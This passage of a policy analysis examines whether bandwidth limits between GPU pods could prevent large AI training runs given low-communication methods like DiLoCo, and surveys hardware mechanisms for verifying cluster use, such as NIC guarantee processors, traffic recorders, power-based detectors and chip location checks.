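The original DiLoCo still sends all the weights at once, so it needs either a fast link for a short time or a long pause on a slow one. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes.

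First, they divided the model into fragments of three layers each and exchanged the fragments at different times. For a 24-layer model, this reduces the peak load on the link eightfold. Second, the groups kept training while a fragment was being sent and merged it a few steps later. Delaying the merge by up to ten steps raised the loss, another measure of prediction error, by less than 0.2%. Third, the groups sent their changes as 4-bit numbers. This did no measurable harm, whereas setting some of the changes to zero to save bandwidth made the model clearly worse. The 100-fold compression that Scher and Thiergart assume relies partly on dropping values like this, so it may be too optimistic.

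The next table shows results for a model with a billion weights, two groups and 250 billion tokens. The training times are estimates.

| | Ordinary training | Streaming DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Data exchanged (TB) | 4,418 | 11 |
| Hours with unlimited bandwidth | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| Hours at 1 Gb/s | 1,097 | 8.75 |
| Final loss | 2.45 | 2.45 |

The 400-fold reduction in data comes from exchanging updates once every 100 steps and using a quarter of the bits for each value. In simulations, chips training a model with 100 billion weights could stay busy 95% of the time with a link of 1 to 5 Gb/s, about the same speed as a model with a billion weights needs. Larger models send more data, but each step also takes longer, which leaves more time to send it.

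DiLoCo needs extra memory because each group also stores the shared weights and the momentum, which raises the numbers kept per weight between steps from three in ordinary training to five. The streaming version can leave most of the extra data in server RAM and fetch one fragment at a time. Douillard and colleagues say this takes under 10 milliseconds for a 100-billion-weight model, but they assume 2 TB/s, which is an HBM speed. Over a 63 GB/s link to server RAM, moving the same 20 GB to one GPU would take about a third of a second. That is still a short delay, especially as many GPUs would share the work.

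### How the loss changes with model size

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models of nine sizes with both methods, using 20 tokens per weight. The DiLoCo groups exchanged results every 30 steps. These are some of their results, with DiLoCo's loss relative to ordinary training:

| Weights | Loss, ordinary training | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
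|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | +0.2% | |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | |

DiLoCo gives worse results with more copies of the model, but Charles and colleagues conclude that it improves relative to ordinary training as models grow. Their results show this clearly up to 2.4 billion weights. With four copies, however, the penalty relative to ordinary training was slightly larger at 10 billion weights than at 4 billion. They tuned the two largest models less carefully, which might explain the increase, but the result is still a reason not to extrapolate the trend to frontier models.

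Small differences in loss can represent a lot of compute. Charles and colleagues' formula for ordinary training implies that the 0.3% penalty at 10 billion weights is equivalent to losing about 6% of the compute, and the 1.1% penalty for eight copies at 2.4 billion weights is equivalent to losing about 20%. A developer with no other way to train a model would probably accept either penalty.

The paper also simulates the link speed that larger models would need. For a model like DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion weights, ordinary training between sites needs 324 Gb/s to keep the chips busy half the time. DiLoCo with exchanges every 300 steps needs 1.7 Gb/s to do the same, and 28 Gb/s to keep them busy 95% of the time. The simulation doesn't include the streaming version's improvements.

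### Results from 2026

DiLoCo's groups still have to wait for one another at each exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, removes this requirement. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more tokens, and sends back the combined result. A group that has failed or fallen behind rejoins later.

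Google's engineers tested the method on models with up to 9 billion weights. In the longest test, a model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens in eight groups, averaged 69.8% on a set of text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training. Results were similarly close for mixture-of-experts models. After further training on tasks such as mathematics and coding, the DiLoCo model did better than the ordinarily trained one at mathematics but worse on a test of general knowledge.

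*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) also reports a training run over real long-distance links. Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions, using 2 to 5 Gb/s of bandwidth between them. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. The company Prime Intellect had already used DiLoCo to train a 10-billion-weight model on servers in several countries.

Google's main motive seems to be reliability, since a failure in one group of chips doesn't stop the others. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, chips split into eight groups spent 88% of their time on useful work. Douillard's announcement compares this with 27% for ordinary training, but the paper also tests a stronger version of ordinary training that can continue with fewer chips and reaches 58%. The advantage over even that version gives developers good reason to improve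 low-communication training whether or not governments limit networks.

Some recent evidence is less favourable. The Google paper acknowledges that Acker and colleagues found in 2025 that a version of DiLoCo performed worse than ordinary training. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) argues that DiLoCo reduces communication but combines the copies less well as a result. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact exchange with an approximate one, which keeps chips busier on slow links and trains about as well as DiLoCo. But its largest models had only about a billion weights.

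The next table gives the approximate compute used in the main tests, most of it calculated from the number of weights and tokens:

| Test | Weights | Copies | FLOP | DiLoCo against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DiLoCo | 150 million | 8 | 2 × 10²⁰ | perplexity 15.02 against 15.30 |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 1 billion | 2 | 2 × 10²¹ | loss 2.45 against 2.45 |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 4 | 1 × 10²² | loss 2.096 against 2.090 |
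| Decoupled DiLoCo | 5 billion | 8 | 3 × 10²² | text benchmarks 69.8% against 70.1% |

If Google trained its 12-billion-weight model on 20 tokens per weight, the run would have used about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Grok 4 used roughly 17,000 times as much compute as the largest run in the table. These tests make it likely that low-communication training works for models with well over 10 billion weights, but they don't show that it works at the frontier.

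### A trillion-weight model in pods

Suppose a developer wants to train the trillion-weight model from the earlier calculations in pods of 128 Rubin GPUs. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, a pod processes about 34,000 tokens per second. Training on 20 trillion tokens in three months would require about 74 pods, each with its own copy of the model. If the pods share a batch of 55 million tokens, as large as Upstage's, each step takes 22 seconds, so 500 steps take three hours.

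An ordinary exchange moves 4 TB per copy. With 4-bit numbers, it moves 1 TB. The times over a single link are:

| Link per pod | 4 TB | 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 80 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 1 Gb/s | 9 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 Mb/s | 1 year | 93 days |

With ordinary training, even one 400 Gb/s link per pod would be too slow, because each 22-second step would need an 80-second exchange. With exchanges every 500 steps, 1 Gb/s is just enough, because the 2.2 hours of compressed transfers fit into the three hours of calculation. If the model has 100 layers in 33 fragments, each fragment takes about four minutes to send, or 11 steps, which is close to the ten-step delay that did almost no harm in the streaming tests.

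At 1 Mb/s, the same exchange takes over 700 times longer than the calculation. Even with the 100-fold compression that Scher and Thiergart assume, training would take about 30 times longer, so a three-month run would take more than seven years.

A limit in gigabits per second therefore looks too weak to prevent large training runs, while a limit of about a megabit per second would be a serious obstacle. This depends heavily on how often the pods need to exchange results. Scher and Thiergart assume 100 steps between exchanges. With 500 steps, the slowdown they calculate for the Llama model falls from 100-fold to about 20-fold.

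Two other limits would remain even if communication took no time. One is the number of copies. Charles and colleagues' combined formula, fitted to runs with up to eight copies, predicts about 5% higher loss with 74 copies than with one, which is equivalent to losing almost two-thirds of the compute. The formula probably overstates the penalty for extra copies, because it assumes that the penalty doesn't shrink as models grow. The Google paper gives one reason for the penalty, which is that different groups' changes point in almost unrelated directions and so largely cancel out when averaged. Google's engineers reduce this problem by averaging the size and the direction of the changes separately.

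Memory is the other limit, because each pod has to hold a complete copy of the model. A trillion-weight model has about 16 TB of training state, but 128 H100s have only 10 TB of HBM. If a copy spans two pods, every token's intermediate results must cross the slow link, and exchanging weights less often doesn't help. With the layer size in the earlier calculations, a 1 Mb/s link could carry fewer than two tokens per second. A pod of 128 Rubin GPUs has 37 TB of HBM, so the same chip limit would allow much larger models than with H100s.

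### Inference and reinforcement learning

A pod limit would, by design, affect inference much less than training, so it would also do little to slow the parts of training that consist of inference. In reinforcement learning, many pods could generate answers separately and send them as text to the pod that updates the model. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar problem with synthetic data, which developers generate with one model to train another. If most of the compute goes into generating text, slow links between pods won't delay the work much.

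The pods that write the answers would still need updated weights from time to time. A trillion 16-bit weights occupy 2 TB, and sending them to a pod at 1 Mb/s would take about six months. How much the limit slows reinforcement learning therefore depends on how long a pod can keep using old weights before its answers stop being useful.

Some forms of inference also move a lot of data. Operators sometimes process a question in one place, generate the answer in another, and send the key-value cache between them. At 1 Mb/s, sending the 1.3 GB cache of a short conversation with a 70-billion-weight model would take three hours. According to Prasanna, recalculating such a cache is faster than sending it unless the link carries at least 9 to 14 Gb/s. Under a pod limit, operators would have to generate the answer in the same pod that processed the question, or process the question again in the second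 pod.

### The cost to legitimate users

Companies that serve text from a few models would probably be least affected by the limit. Those that generate images or video could need far more than 1 Mb/s, and Scher and Thiergart are unsure how to accommodate them. They suggest restricting many pods to text and supervising the others more closely. Companies that change models often would have to wait for the next period of fast access.

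Developers of medium-sized models would be hit harder. DeepSeek's V3 used 2,048 GPUs, enough to fill 16 pods, although its training compute was less than a hundredth of Grok 4's. A treaty aimed only at the largest runs would need exemptions for such projects, and inspectors would have to check that each one stayed within its permitted size.

The proposed limit is also too low for current hardware. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, a pod of 128 Rubin GPUs could read about 250,000 tokens per second with the Llama model that Scher and Thiergart used, which is 4 Mb/s of uncompressed text. With a model like V3, which uses only 37 billion weights per token, the traffic would be 47 Mb/s. Raising the limit to 47 Mb/s would reduce the slowdown for the trillion-weight training run from over 700-fold to about 16-fold. Scher and Thiergart expect that text could be compressed to less than one bit per token,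 which would cut V3's traffic to less than 3 Mb/s. The limit could then stay low only if operators compressed text reliably.

Pods would also have to be smaller, because 128 Rubin GPUs at the same efficiency could do about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, half the compute of V3, without using any outside link. Sixteen GPUs could do an eighth as much. Their 4.6 TB of HBM is enough to serve a trillion-weight model at 16 bits but not to train one, which takes 16 TB of training state. However, the processors that come with them can have another 12 TB of RAM, bringing the total just above 16 TB. A limit on pod size would therefore have to cover server RAM as well as chips, and smaller pods would make inference on large models slower or more expensive.

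## Can network and memory hardware verify how a cluster is used?

Limits on the links between pods are meant to make large training runs too slow to be worthwhile. Another approach leaves the links fast and uses the hardware around the accelerators to check what the owner is running. This approach now has several detailed designs but few working devices.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

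*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to AI chips. The guarantee processor is a small computer that monitors the data and instructions entering and leaving the accelerator and checks them against a rule. The enclosure surrounds the accelerator and the guarantee processor and detects attempts to open it.

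The owner could then give another government a signed statement that, for example, a model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The statement would not reveal the model, the code or the exact FLOP count. Optionally, the guarantee processor could also block calculations that break a rule.

### Why the NIC is a candidate

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers which existing part could do the guarantee processor's job and finds the NIC especially promising. Data travelling between servers has to pass through it. Modern NICs already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits, and can read an accelerator's HBM directly. Operators can also replace NICs without redesigning the accelerator. For example, Amazon puts its own NICs in its NVL72 systems.

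Encryption would let the NIC control which other devices can read its data. A guarantee processor that manages the keys can therefore identify which accelerators are working together, and could reveal that an owner had declared one large cluster as several small ones.

The NIC is also a cheap place to encrypt because less data passes through it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. For all the traffic between an H100 and its HBM, that would be

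3 × 10¹² × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 11%

of the chip's 8-bit arithmetic speed. For NVLink it would be about 3%, and for the connection that leads to the NIC only 0.5%.

The NIC's main weakness is that it can't monitor NVLink traffic, so it would miss a model trained entirely inside one rack. But a frontier run needs many racks, and their traffic has to cross the scale-out network. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack could do about 9 × 10²³ FLOP in three months, roughly a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek's V3.

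Reading HBM through the NIC could fill some of the gap, but a sophisticated owner might falsify the data as it passes through other components. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which hides a program's data from the machine's operator, also blocked other companies' devices from reading HBM this way.

### Other places to put the checks

| Part | What it can observe | Main advantage | Main drawback |
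|---|---|---|---|
| Processor on the accelerator | nearly everything on the chip | hard to alter | needs the chip designer's help |
| Logic in the HBM stack | weights and results in memory | could suit many kinds of accelerator | needs new HBM |
| NIC | traffic between servers, and possibly HBM | sits on the data path and is replaceable | misses NVLink traffic |
| Server's management controller | power use, and possibly HBM | easy to replace | off the main data path, so easier to deceive |
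| Separate recording device | traffic on the cables it is attached to | needs no change to the accelerators | sees nothing else |

Nvidia reportedly builds 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors into each GPU. Of the parts in the table, they are the best placed to observe how the hardware is used, but their designs are proprietary and only Nvidia can approve new firmware for them.

HBM is an attractive place for checks because it is widely used and few companies supply it. HBM-based checks are still only an idea, though, since today's stacks have little or no programmable logic. Samsung and SK hynix are trying to add some so that memory can do part of the accelerator's work, and the same circuits could also take snapshots of memory or recheck a few calculations.

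### One check from start to finish

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, design a recording device for the links between a data centre and the outside world. Suppose an operator declares that a data centre only answers users' questions with one particular model. A check would work like this:

1. The operator declares the model and keeps a copy of all the data that enters and leaves.
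2. The device calculates a hash of each record and sends only the hash to the inspectors. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but doesn't reveal the data itself.
3. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random. The operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which recalculates the hashes.
4. The facility runs the declared model on the same questions and compares the answers.

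If a hash doesn't match, the operator has supplied data that differs from what crossed the cable. If the hash matches but rerunning the computation gives a different answer, some other program may have produced the original. A small difference is weak evidence of this, because the same model can give slightly different results on repeated runs. The inspectors would have to decide in advance how much difference to tolerate, and an operator could try to hide information within that tolerance.

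The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random samples find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 samples, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand.

Cankaya and colleagues aim for this device to stop the operator from secretly getting the results of a secret training run out of the data centre. It would not detect a run that stays inside. The researchers also plan recorders for the internal network. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes such recorders for links as short as the one between a chip and its HBM. Internal recorders would have to rely on hashes or random samples, because a single Rubin GPU can send 17 petabytes a day through its NICs.

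Petrie and Aarne would do the recalculation inside the server, so that no data has to leave it. The guarantee processor only needs to check a small part of each result. Multiplying two matrices of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers takes 2 trillion operations, but recalculating 100 randomly chosen entries takes 2 million. If 5% of the entries were wrong, this check would find at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

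### Looking for undeclared work

A correct sample shows that the declared work took place, but not that the accelerators did nothing else. Scher and Thiergart propose accounting for every chip-hour and showing that too few remain for a prohibited run. This accounting would have to be very accurate. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, an unexplained 5% of chip-hours over three months would be enough for about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly five times the compute used to train V3.

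*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that network devices might also be able to confirm that most of a cluster's memory holds particular data, such as random numbers. An inspector could use this check to ensure that too little memory is left for training. The weights of a trillion-weight model take up 2 TB of a Vera Rubin rack's 20.7 TB of HBM. If random numbers filled another 15 TB, the 16 TB of training state would not fit. But the inspector would also have to fill the rack's 54 TB of server RAM, which could otherwise hold the training state, and the operator would lose space for users' conversations.

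Petrie and Aarne also describe a way to count the operations used to produce a model. Each NIC keeps a list with one entry per accelerator and attaches the list to all the data it sends. The receiving NIC copies any entry that is higher than the matching entry in its own list.

Keeping a separate entry for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, A would add B's 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own 2,000 and record 5,000. With separate entries, A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. A list for a million accelerators would take only about 30 MB.

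An owner could try to evade the count by stopping a training run partway, exporting the weights and re-importing them as new data. Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to vouch for large imports, or make the owner wait. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month wait between runs, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than two years.

### Checking where a chip is

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so another machine can't easily answer for it.

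No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets an answer after 5 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres away, so an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, or about 26 through optical fibre. A slow answer is less informative, because a busy network could also cause the delay.

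*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the cost at under $1 million for new firmware and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari cites the same 2024 study for a total below $1 million over several years. Either amount is tiny compared with Nvidia's revenue.

The method doesn't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and it doesn't identify who is using them. Someone who stole a chip's key or took over one of the servers could also fake the chip's location. Still, a location check would be harder to fool than some inspections, because a non-working replica of a server couldn't answer a signed message. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro put false labels on such replicas to hide that the real servers had gone to China.

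Engineers have built a basic version of chip tracking for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, reportedly starting with Blackwell chips. Requiring tracking by law is more controversial. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, while the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

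The committee's text gives the Commerce Department a year to require some way of detecting smuggled chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that location checks are only one option and that "periodic" inspections would satisfy the bill even if owners could prepare for them. The annual defence bill that a senior House Republican released on 8 December included new tracking requirements, presumably a version of this bill (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The House had not yet voted on the defence bill at the time of that report.

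### What operators and vendors already know

Cloud companies already collect much of the information a regulator would want. According to Ansari, their billing and fraud systems record which accelerators a customer uses and for how long, how they are connected, and how much power and network bandwidth they use. The H100 also has counters for operations, memory accesses, NVLink traffic and power.

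This information goes to the company that runs the machines, not to a government. A regulator could require cloud companies to report it, but a customer could split a job among several providers, and companies with their own data centres would have to report on themselves. Nvidia's software for managing large numbers of GPUs is opt-in, so an owner with something to hide can decline it. Engineers built the counters for debugging, so they aren't designed to resist tampering.

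### What tests have found

The best experimental results so far come from measuring electricity, not network traffic or memory. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded the current flowing into a GPU for 23.4 hours while it was idle, training or doing inference. Kimpson trained a detector only on the permitted activities, idling and inference, then tested it on training, including training disguised in five ways.

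The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained training. When the GPU alternated between declared inference and hidden training, the detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

At that false alarm rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with one detector each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should set off thousands at once, but Kimpson's experiment doesn't test this. He also found that an operator can make the detector miss later training by secretly training a model while the inspectors are recording "permitted" work.

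*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses a broader set of power measurements from an H200, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of program. Of its 1,610 five-second recordings, 680 are adversarial.

Some evidence supports using network and memory signals too. Ansari cites classifiers that used power, network bandwidth, memory bandwidth and processor activity to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But the operators in those tests weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who are.

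### Which proposals are ready

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-level scale, from currently deployable to speculative. The next table regroups the relevant ones by what they still need, and adds the recording device and the retrofitted guarantee processor:

| Available now | Needs development, but works with existing chips | Needs new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records | Location checks | Tamper-resistant operation counters |
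| Rough power monitoring | Classifiers that resist cheating | Guarantee processors built into accelerators |
| Classifiers for cooperative operators | Recording devices on network links | Checks inside HBM |
| Physical inspections | Guarantee processors in NICs | |

The middle column covers a wide range. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration of their recorder in a few months. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor for existing chips in under two years. Ansari is more cautious and puts all guarantee processors in the category that still needs basic research and development. This caution seems justified, since the only prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power and isn't on the data path.

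New chips would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for those chips to replace older ones in frontier training, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

### Objections and replies

The owner has physical possession of the hardware and can tamper with it. Petrie and Aarne concede that a government could probably defeat the best enclosures that exist today. But to hide a large training run, it would have to tamper with many devices without leaving a trace. If an owner left visible damage on 1% of a cluster's devices, inspecting 300 at random would reveal it 95% of the time. Ansari likewise argues that the standard should be reliable evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than perfect protection.

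Sealed enclosures, like fixed sets of chips, would make repairs harder. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing spare accelerators inside so that a rack can keep working after a failure, but the spares would make the rack more expensive.

Developers also worry about exposing their secrets. A guarantee processor would address this by running its checks locally and reporting only the result, and a recording device would send out only hashes. Secrecy is harder to keep when a sample is rerun, because someone has to handle the original data, and Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order".

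Governments and chip buyers fear that a foreign power could use the same hardware to spy on them or switch off their chips. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." According to a campaign page for the US bill, *The Chip Security Act*, the bill states that it doesn't require kill switches or anything else that hinders a chip's operation. That may reassure American companies more than Chinese ones, since Congress could change the law.

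Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the chip's design, checking randomly chosen chips against it, and accepting new firmware only if several governments have signed it. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that doesn't need a jointly trusted processor. It uses passive optical splitters, which let the operator see everything the inspectors receive.

For the millions of accelerators already in use, a replacement NIC or an external recorder is the most practical option. Replaceable parts would also reduce dependence on Nvidia. A guarantee processor on the data path can work without access to the accelerator's internals, so a similar one could work with Google's or Huawei's chips. Large cloud companies would still have to adapt their own network and encryption systems, which Petrie and Aarne expect to be costly.

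### What feasibility studies cannot establish

None of these devices would help with a cluster that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous models come to need less compute, the first part of a treaty to fail will be finding hidden clusters. They report that Epoch AI has located data centres holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could do better. But satellites may miss sites that use less than about 10 megawatts, which is enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s.

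A laboratory test also can't show how well a method would work against a government that has studied it for years. Kimpson chose the five disguises himself, and a determined operator would look for others. A better test would give an independent team the full design, a working cluster and several months to hide a training run. Even that test wouldn't show whether rival governments would let each other's inspectors install the equipment.
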